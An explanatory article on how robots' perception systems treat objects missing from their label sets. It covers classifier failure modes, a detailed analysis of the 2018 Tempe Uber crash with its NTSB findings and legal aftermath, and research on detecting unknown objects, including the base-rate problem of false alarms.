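# What robots should do about objects their perception systems have no category for

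## What happens when a robot meets an object it has no category for?

Many robots sort what they sense into a fixed list of categories, called a label set, which their developers choose before the robot goes to work. A self-driving car's label set might include vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, while a warehouse robot's might include pallet, shelf and person. An unmodelled object is a real object whose category is missing from the label set. For the car, this might be a mattress that has fallen off a van, a loose horse, or something a child is riding that the developers didn't anticipate. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, argues that robots cannot rely on fixed lists, because once in use they can encounter objects that were absent from their training.

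A missing category need not cause harm, since a robot can steer around an object without identifying it. But in 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, the car's software had put her in three different classes within a few seconds before it hit her.

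After such cases, the people who write safety standards must decide what a robot has to do about objects outside its label set. Investigators must decide who is responsible for the harm: the person supervising the machine, the company that built it, or the authorities that allowed it on the road. Much of the evidence comes from cars, so builders of warehouse trucks, delivery robots and drones need to know which lessons apply to their own machines.

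### From sensor to brake

Perception software runs in stages, each of which passes its output to the next. The developers of Autoware, an open-source system for automated driving, publish its design in enough detail to follow one object, such as a cyclist thirty metres ahead, through every stage.

A robot first collects data from its sensors. Cameras produce images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses to produce a cloud of points in space, and radar measures distance and speed. Detection then picks out a patch of the image or a cluster of points as one object and draws a box around it. Classification gives the box a label, such as "cyclist", with a probability. In many systems a single neural network does both at once, so an object that fits no label may not get a box at all.

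Tracking then links the boxes from one moment to the next. In Autoware's *Perception component design*, this stage gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. Path prediction then estimates where the object is likely to go, which depends heavily on its label. In Autoware's *map_based_prediction*, the documentation for an earlier version of the prediction stage, cars, buses and trucks are predicted to follow the road, while people and motorcycles are predicted to continue in a straight line unless they are near a crosswalk. A package listed in ROS Index, a directory of robot software, has only three labels (vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist) and generates future paths differently for each.

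The perception system passes the cyclist to the planning stage as a short record. Autoware's *Perception* page specifies the record's contents: a probability that the object exists, labels with their probabilities, position, velocity, acceleration, shape, and a set of predicted paths. The planning stage compares those paths with the robot's intended path and changes the robot's course or speed if they conflict. The control stage turns that decision into steering and braking.

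Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, call the output of perception the world model and note that it typically contains a list of objects. A planner that works only from such a list inherits any errors from the earlier stages. Autoware's planner, however, also receives the unlabeled points of any obstacle. This is a form of class-agnostic detection, which means finding that something occupies a space without deciding what it is.

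### Why the classifier always picks a label

A closed-set classifier must give every input one of its known labels because it divides all the probability among them. The network computes a score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total.

Take a mattress lying in the road, and a classifier with three labels that gives it these scores:

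| Label | Score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |

The probabilities always add up to 1, and there is no row for "none of these". The 0.63 is the probability that the mattress is a vehicle if it has to be a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, although it looks like moderate confidence that the mattress is a vehicle.

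Softmax also discards useful information about how high the scores are overall. Subtracting ten from every score, giving −8, −9 and −9.5, does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. An object that resembles all three categories fairly well can therefore produce the same output as one that resembles none of them. The winning probability can also be high. If the mattress had scored 5.0 for vehicle and the same as before for the others, the classifier would have returned 0.97.

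*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes a network that has to give an unfamiliar object one of its known labels, and often does so with high confidence. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on spotting aircraft in radar images, traces the same errors to the requirement that the known categories' probabilities sum to 1.

Adding a fourth label can help with objects that resemble the examples used to train it. Some systems keep an "other" class for detected objects that fit none of the named categories, and many detectors learn a "background" class from examples of things to disregard. The 2017 paper separates "known unknowns", for which developers have labelled negative examples, from "unknown unknowns", which never appeared in training, and notes that nobody can train a system on the second kind. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) reports an earlier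 finding by Dhamija and colleagues that leading detectors often gave unknown objects a known label with high confidence, even though their training had included a background class.

Other methods try to detect when something falls outside the known categories. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the data a model learned from. Open-set recognition sorts inputs into known categories but can also label them "none of the known categories". For example, the benchmark in *DriveOSS* (2026) first uses a closed-set model to assign each lidar point one of 19 classes, then moves any point whose anomaly score passes a fixed threshold to an extra "outlier" class. Flagging whole objects as unknown is harder because, as *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) explains, the detector must first separate them from the background.

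### Four things that can happen to an unmodelled object

The robot may not detect the object at all. Detectors learn to find objects in their known classes and disregard everything else, and they drop any box whose score falls below a threshold. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined how Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector trained on the categories in a set of driving images, responded to photographs meant to contain none of those categories. In one set, it detected nothing in 59% of the photographs. These were general photographs, not road scenes, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a car would miss a mattress on the road, but it does show that detectors commonly report nothing. Montoya and colleagues point out that the usual test scores don't capture these misses, because they are calculated only from the boxes a detector produces. A missed object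 has no track or predicted path, and unless some other channel reports an obstacle, the planner treats the space as free.

The robot may instead assign the object to a known category. The object then gets a box, a track and a predicted path, so the output looks normal, but the path is one for a different kind of thing. Under rules like Autoware's, a loose horse labelled as a car is predicted to follow the lane, while one labelled as a pedestrian is predicted to move in a straight line. Montoya and colleagues found that unknown objects resembling a known category were easier to locate than unfamiliar-looking ones, but were also more often mistaken for the known thing. How much this matters depends on which two things are confused. Mistaking a zebra for a horse would probably matter little to a planner, since the two move alike.

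A third possibility is that the robot puts the object in an "other" class. That label is accurate, but its usefulness depends on what the rest of the software does with it. The Tempe car's software had three named classes plus "other", and the NTSB found that it assigned "other" objects no goal, treated their current position as static, and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* makes a milder version of the same assumption by default. It estimates the velocity of unknown objects but does not pass that velocity on. Treating an unknown object as static works for a cardboard box but very badly for a person, and the "other" class may contain either.

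Finally, the label may change from moment to moment. A slight change of angle or light can change the label of an object that falls between categories. *COVTrack++* (2026) describes how detection confidence can dip below the threshold between two nearly identical frames of video, so that the box disappears and the object's track breaks into fragments. A change of label can also break a track. In Autoware's default settings, a new detection can join an existing track only if the two labels belong to the same group. Cars, trucks, buses and trailers form one group, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians form another, and "unknown" is on its own. So an object relabelled from car to truck keeps its track, while one relabelled from unknown to pedestrian has to start a new one, with no past positions from which to work out a speed. The Tempe software was stricter and disregarded an object's tracking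 history whenever its class changed. If the label changes often enough, an object can cross a road in full view of the sensors without building up the history needed to show that it is crossing. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), a survey, also warns that jittery frame-by-frame output can carry through to later stages of the system and make a vehicle behave erratically.

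Engineers usually treat flicker by smoothing labels over time, which can bias the result toward named labels. The traffic-sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) takes a vote over recent frames and locks the winning label. Once a named label has locked, "unknown" results no longer count against it, but a named label can easily replace a locked "unknown". The paper's reasoning is that suppressing an "unknown" does less harm than suppressing a real change of sign. That may well be true of signs, but under the same rule, an object in the road whose label wavers between "unknown" and "vehicle" would end up labeled a vehicle. This would steady the track but hide the only hint that something was odd.

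### Failures that look alike in the news

News reports often say that a robot "failed to recognise" something, but the phrase covers failures with different causes. The category may be missing from the label set, as with the mattress, or the software may miss an object whose category is in the set. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi tracked the front half, disregarded the back half, and ran into the bus. A longer label set would not have helped, because buses are already a standard category.

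In other cases, the software could recognise every object and still not understand the arrangement. Koopman and Widen mention a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A perfect list of the cones, barriers and workers at such a site would not include the fact that the road is closed. Hoss and colleagues divide the uncertainties in a world model into those about an object's state (such as a speed estimated too low), its existence and its class, and a closed road fits none of these categories.

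Some incidents are hard to classify. Koopman and Widen also report robotaxis dragging downed power lines along the street. The software could have lacked a category for the lines, missed them or misread the scene, and a short account of the incident isn't enough to tell which. Even the Tempe crash doesn't fit neatly in the first group, since "pedestrian" was one of the software's labels. It still helps to ask which kind of failure occurred each time, because the remedies differ. Letting the software answer "none of these" helps with the mattress, but does little for the bus and nothing for the wet concrete.

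### What the robot does next

A fallback is the behaviour a robot switches to when it cannot rely on its normal perception or plan. It might slow down, stop, take a wider path or call a human. The simplest fallback barely needs perception. The robot slows or stops when it detects any object, whatever it is, inside a surrounding zone called a protective field. The drawback is false stops, where the robot slows or stops for something that posed no danger.

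An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. For the Tempe car, these included premapped routes and most weather short of heavy rain and snow. The objects that may turn up on a road are harder to list in advance than roads and weather, so a vehicle can be inside its ODD and still meet something outside its label set. When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, and aims for a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Stopping can still create risks. Koopman and Widen point out that a robotaxi that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can block an ambulance or a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its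 work, though none definitively harmed anyone.

Two more terms come from safety engineering. Traditional standards deal mainly with malfunctions, such as a part breaking or software departing from its design. A closed-set classifier is built to choose one of its labels, so a robot that labels a mattress as a vehicle has not malfunctioned in this sense. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers such cases. It means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but falls short because its specification left something out or its technology has limits. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It is hard to write one for unmodelled objects because the argument has to cover objects that its author cannot list.

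## What went wrong in the 2018 Tempe crash, and who was held responsible?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was heading north on Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat in the driver's seat. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle across the road from the median, on the car's left. There was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car, according to *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Wired's account of the aftermath.

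Uber gave the NTSB the car's recorded data, so investigators could reconstruct what the software did almost moment by moment. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It behaved as designed, so the crash is the kind SOTIF covers.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar picked Herzberg up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and she was about three metres out from the median. The NTSB listed each change of label and predicted path from then on:

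| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between left lane and static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
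| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car slowed slightly during this time, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the object as "other", located it partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer past it on the right. The software treated the object as stationary, but Herzberg was walking from left to right, so the planned manoeuvre would have steered the car into her path.

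By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had relabelled her as a bicycle and predicted that it would be directly in front of the car. There was no longer room to steer around it, and the software registered an emergency. It then held off braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and started a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

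### Three design rules

The software had an "other" class for objects it detected but couldn't identify. The problem was that it treated every object in this class as static. Its path-prediction stage worked from goals, such as "follow this lane", and an unknown object had no known goal. The software handled an object whose direction it didn't know in the same way as one it knew was standing still. Adding more labels would not have fixed this, because some objects would still have ended up in "other".

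Another rule discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed, so each time the system relabelled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object that did not appear to be moving. This happened several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

Without flicker, a wrong label could still have led to a wrong prediction. Whenever the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" held for long enough, the software assigned the object the goal of travelling with the traffic, and predicted that it would move up the left lane alongside the car. Even the correct label might not have been enough, since the software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their observed speed, and only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

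Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had trained the operators to deal with jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

The third rule was called action suppression. The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g), or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared the car would make extreme manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist. The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began.

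After a brief pause, the car braked if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though braking as hard as the limits allowed could have made the impact less severe. The NTSB accepted that the pause may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where errors are normal, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk to the public.

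### Could the car have stopped in time?

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. It was travelling at 20 m/s, and its software allowed up to 7 m/s² of braking. If it had immediately slowed at that rate, it would have stopped in about 29 metres (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 20² ÷ (2 × 7)).

The software also limited jerk, the rate at which braking could build up. At 5 m/s³, reaching 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds. The car covers 25.7 metres in that time and slows to 15.1 m/s. It then needs another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7), or 16.3 metres, for a total of 42 metres, which leaves 32 metres to spare. Even a second of suppressed braking would have used only 20 of those. Stopping from the original distance would not have counted as an emergency anyway, because steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have been enough.

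The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the recorded speeds put the car only about 22 metres away. Removing just the one-second pause that followed would have helped very little. The software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it would only have sounded its alarm and begun slowing gradually a second earlier. Even if it had braked as hard as those limits allowed, with braking building up at 5 m/s³, the car would have hit her at roughly 35 mph. The limits mattered more than the pause. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force immediately. Real brakes take a moment to build up, but the impact would have been much slower.

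A more cautious rule would have left the car enough distance to brake if it had applied early. A car that slowed for any nearby object whose label kept changing could have begun braking 2.7 seconds before impact, when it was still about 50 metres away. A rule triggered only by an "other" object entering the car's lane would have applied at 1.5 seconds, too late to stop within the software's limits.

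The arithmetic doesn't show whether the cautious rule would be a good one. At 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was in the next lane and the system labelled her a vehicle. Cars pass vehicles in the next lane all the time. Judging the rule would require data from more than this one crash, on how often the system changes its labels for harmless objects and how many false stops would result.

The car also had automatic emergency braking fitted by Volvo, but Uber's software disabled it whenever the software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. Fortune (2019) reported an earlier finding by federal investigators that Uber disabled automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

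Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them. The car did not need to stop completely in those runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. These results are good evidence for braking hard, even late, but weaker evidence for braking without identifying the object, because Volvo's system was built to recognise vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals.

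### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. By the time it resumed in December 2018, it had changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to be able to predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had also phased out action suppression, and the car would now brake hard even if that could only reduce the severity of a crash. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the 7 m/s² cap stayed the same, that change alone would shorten the stopping distance from 20 m/s by about 10 metres, to 32 metres. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency.

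Uber told the NTSB that it had rerun the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and correctly predicted her path. It began braking more than four seconds before that moment and avoided her.

Uber ran this simulation itself, using software it had revised after studying the crash, so success was to be expected. That success also depended on labeling Herzberg correctly, and the simulation doesn't show how the new software would have handled her if she had stayed in the "other" class. Keeping her past positions should have helped, since they would have revealed her movement under any label, but the NTSB's list of changes includes no new rule specifically for "other" objects.

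Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped action suppression. That is encouraging, but Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at that speed needs far less room to stop, so it has less reason to brake for objects that are still distant and hard to identify.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and one of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet Uber used to log events, but the tablet's records showed no activity at the time. The NTSB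 estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding.

Uber's failings came next, as contributing factors. It had assessed risks and supervised its operators poorly, and had done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention when they watch a reliable machine. It had no safety division. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

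The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly affected by the methamphetamine in her blood, as a factor. It listed weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department as another. The state required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car.

Its six recommendations dealt with how testing is managed. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require safety assessments from developers and evaluate them. It asked Arizona to approve tests only after experts had reviewed a developer's plan for crashes and inattentive operators, and asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to urge other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. None of the recommendations specifies how software should treat an object it cannot identify.

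The NTSB ranked the causes of the crash, but by regulation it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

### What the courts and prosecutors did

The local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She cited a thorough review of the evidence but did not explain her reasoning. The NTSB did not adopt its final report until eight months later. Polk thought the crash video probably misrepresented what a person in the driver's seat could have seen. She recommended that an expert analyze it and returned the case to Maricopa County.

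Tempe police had by then called the crash "entirely avoidable". In August 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, according to Wired. She was the only person to face charges. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The plea agreement allowed the offence to become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

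Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, for a sum the daughter described to Wired as in the low millions. It settled with her parents and son some months later. The daughter also sued Arizona for negligence. The state replied that Uber was "vicariously liable", meaning responsible as an employer for what its employee did, and the case was dismissed. Neither the settlements nor the lawsuit produced a ruling on whether the software's design was negligent.

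### Did the operator take the blame for the design?

When prosecutors charged Vasquez, Streetsblog's *Human Driver of Driverless Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported safety advocates' objections that Uber, the carmaker and the designers of the road should be held accountable too. The median where Herzberg started to cross had a brick path that looked like a walkway, next to signs telling people not to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

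Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, offered a general explanation of why blame falls this way. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology. Elish argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, software and operators, while responsibility stays with the operator. The operator's remaining task is to step in suddenly when something goes wrong, which people do badly.

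One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control in the confusion. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when such a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

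Uber's software fits this description closely. Uber designed it to leave emergencies to the operator, but it did not alert her when the emergency began, and its alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Elish, writing before the NTSB's final report, questioned whether it was reasonable to give anyone such a role.

Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives to urge them to put a second operator back in each car. After the crash, a technical programme manager at Uber phoned the detective on the case, worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame. According to Wired, he called Uber "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

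The NTSB's own analysis supports part of this criticism. The agency found that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. According to Visual Expert, a site that analyses human factors in accidents, the NTSB contradicted this analysis when it named the operator's inattention as the cause.

The argument against calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone is that she had too much control. Elish's term is for people who had limited control over what the system did, whereas Vasquez had a brake pedal, an unobstructed view and enough time. Uber also banned phone use while driving, and the NTSB described her longest glance away from the road as a clear example of deliberate distraction. Some of her fellow operators blamed her outright. One of them, whom Uber had fired for taking a photograph at the wheel, rejected any comparison between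 his lapse and hers. Elish notes that not every accident involving automation has a moral crumple zone. After a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer, since the technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned.

This reply makes a convincing case that Vasquez was at fault, but a much weaker one that she alone should have been charged. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it knew that operators sometimes looked away. It still ran software that relied solely on the operator in the worst emergencies. The NTSB faulted both Uber and Vasquez, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Polk did not give a legal reason for the difference, so it is hard to judge whether prosecutors had a good one.

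When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in every car. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

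## Can a robot tell that an object is outside its categories?

A robot can detect some unmodelled objects, but current methods miss many. The best detectors find most of the obstacles in some road tests, but fewer than half of the unmodelled objects in tests on everyday photographs. On a real road, most of the detectors' alarms would probably be false, because dangerous unmodelled objects are rare.

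Most methods give each object, or each pixel, a score for how unfamiliar it looks, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unmodelled objects, which researchers usually call "unknowns", but also flags more familiar ones. Four measures describe this trade-off:

| Measure | Meaning | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on unknowns | Share of unknown objects that the method flags | 100% |
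| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 100% |
| False positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) | Share of known things flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknowns | 0% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random unknown gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known thing | 100% (guessing gives 50%) |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, so AUROC does not depend on choosing one.

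### Scores from the classifier itself

The simplest score uses the probabilities that a classifier already produces. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the highest softmax probability as a sign of how familiar an input is. An input counts as out-of-distribution if max pₖ ≤ δ, where pₖ is the probability of label k and δ is the threshold.

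They found that these probabilities are misleading on their own. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But it tended to give real digits even higher probabilities, so the score ranked a digit above noise 90% of the time. This measure, called the AUROC, was 95% when the network had learned ten kinds of everyday object and the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called the method a baseline "nontrivial to surpass".

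In 2020, Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed energy, a measure that keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards: E = −ln(Σ e^fₖ), where fₖ is the score for label k and the sum runs over all the labels. High energy means that the object resembles none of the known categories. The table compares the two methods on invented scores for a typical car and for the mattress from the first section:

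| Object | Scores for vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car | 9.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.9995 | −9.0 |
| Mattress | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.63 | −2.5 |
| Mattress that looks more like a vehicle | 5.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.97 | −5.0 |

Flagging probabilities below 0.9 catches the mattress in the second row but misses the one in the third. Flagging energies above −7 catches both. Neither rule would catch the mattress if the network gave it a vehicle score of 9.

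Other methods use an object's features, the numbers a network computes before it scores the labels. Similar objects usually have similar features. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues measured how far an object's features z lie from the average μ꜀ of each known class c, using the Mahalanobis distance, √((z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ꜀)). The covariance matrix Σ records how much the features normally vary. If cars typically vary by 3 units in one feature and by 0.5 in another, and the two vary independently, a difference of 3 units counts as a distance of 1 in the first and 6 in the second. The method flags an object that is far from every class.

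Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2022) instead measured the distance from an object to its nearest neighbours in the training data, which works even when a class forms several separate clusters. Both methods depend on the features the network has learned. A network that learned only what separates vehicles from bicycles may not capture what makes a mattress unusual, and may place the mattress close to a known class.

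### Scoring every pixel

Anomaly segmentation scores how unfamiliar each pixel in an image is, so it can flag an object that the detector never put a box around. A network first learns to assign each pixel to a known class, such as road, car or building. The method then computes each pixel's score from the network's class probabilities or features and highlights the regions where the score is high.

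Fishyscapes, a benchmark of street images, shows how far these methods have come. *OoDDINO* (2025) gives these results for its images of small obstacles on the road:

| Method | FPR95 | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 10.36% | 40.34% | 90.82% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.24% | 56.57% | 96.75% |
| RPL, a method from 2023 | 2.52% | 70.61% | 99.39% |
| OoDDINO | 0.06% | 93.12% | 99.42% |

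Average precision is the precision averaged over different levels of recall. It rose by more than 22 points between the last two rows, while AUROC barely changed. AUROC can look excellent when unknowns are rare, because it doesn't depend on how many known pixels could cause false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one class greatly outnumbers the other.

These benchmarks are also narrow. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) describes two popular ones that contain 60 and 110 images. According to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), the standard scoring for Fishyscapes counts only the road and pavement, so false alarms on buildings or trees don't lower a method's score. Mohan adds that some related tests may show a system unknown regions during training, marked as "void", which makes them easier to spot later.

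A planner also needs individual objects, but a highlighted patch of pixels may cover half an object or three at once. UGainS, which groups uncertain pixels into objects, had an average precision of only 8% to 16% on OoDIS, a benchmark that scores each unknown object separately.

### Detectors with an "unknown" label

An object detector can also learn to put a box around an unknown object and label it "unknown". Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained one on artificial examples. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90. An image generator then added these objects to real street scenes, either on empty road or in place of ordinary objects. A second detector checked that each object had appeared and drew a tight box around it. The researchers then trained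 a standard detector on the 10,702 resulting images, with one extra label for everything unusual.

They tested it on real photographs of unusual objects:

| Test set | Unknowns found | Unknowns missed | False detections | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 474 | 83 | 471 | 85% |
| RoadAnomaly | 419 | 312 | 1,222 | 57% |
| LostAndFound | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 | 65% |

VOS, an earlier method that only evaluates boxes an object detector has already drawn, found 3% of the unknowns in RoadObstacle and 17% in LostAndFound. The new detector is a large improvement, but between half and three-quarters of its "unknown" detections were false, even on images chosen because they contain strange objects.

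The detector might have just learned the 90 painted objects, 20 of which also appear in the test sets. To check, Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and trained it again. Average precision fell by at most 1.5 points, so most of the ability seems to carry over to objects outside the list. Adding the extra label reduced average precision on known objects from 40.8% to 38.8%. Worryingly, bicycles had the largest drop, at 3.5 points.

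Results on everyday photographs are weaker. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on photographs with 80 labelled categories, hiding some of the labels so that those objects became unknowns. The detector found 30% to 44% of the unknowns, depending on the test, while the best earlier method in each test found 13% to 32%.

Zhang and colleagues also traced why their starting detector missed so many unknown objects. In one test, it located 61% of them and labelled them correctly, but then dropped them because it could return only 100 boxes per image and ranked patches of background higher. The researchers fixed much of this by ranking boxes by how well each seemed to fit an object of any kind. This suggests that many misses come from how a detector selects its output, which is easier to repair than a failure to locate the object.

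NEST can also place an unknown object in a broader category, such as "animal" for a zebra. This would help a planner, since a zebra, unlike a fallen tree, may move by itself.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, tested a simpler method in CARLA, a driving simulator. They divided 49 object types into 38 known and 11 unknown classes. They trained a detector on the known classes and flagged any detection whose confidence fell below a threshold. They used five of the unknown classes to choose the threshold and kept the other six for the final test.

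Recall on unknown objects was 0.71 for the five classes used to set the threshold, but 0.61 for the six new ones. Recall on known objects in the final test was 0.89. A threshold tuned on one set of unknown objects may therefore do worse on another, although with so few classes, the six new ones may just have been harder. Real roads would probably be harder still, because Chen and colleagues excluded partly hidden objects.

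### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that seems accurate can still raise mostly false alarms when dangerous unmodelled objects are rare. Suppose that one detection in 10,000 is such an object, and that the detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Out of a million detections, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous objects and 49,995 of the other 999,900 detections. Only about one in 500 of its 50,090 alarms is correct.

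In general, precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)), where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of detections that are dangerous unknowns. When p is tiny, f matters far more than r. Perfect recall would barely change the result above, but for half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

The detector in the CARLA study would do worse. Under the formula Chen and colleagues used to set their threshold, a recall of 0.89 on known objects means that the detector raised false alarms on the other 11%. At the same one-in-10,000 rate, about one alarm in 1,800 would be correct.

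The assumed rate of one in 10,000 detections is probably too high. A car that tracks 20 objects ten times a second makes 200 detections a second. If each dangerous object stays in view for five seconds, the assumed rate amounts to a new dangerous object about every 40 minutes. Most drivers meet them much less often. A 5% false positive rate would produce ten false alarms every second.

Measured data shows the same problem. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses STU, a benchmark of lidar scans in which 87,499 of 193,879,969 points, or about one in 2,200, belong to anomalies. If a detector caught 95% of the anomalous points and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about one flagged point in 120 would be correct. Ordinary driving would presumably contain fewer anomalies, since STU was designed to test anomaly detection.

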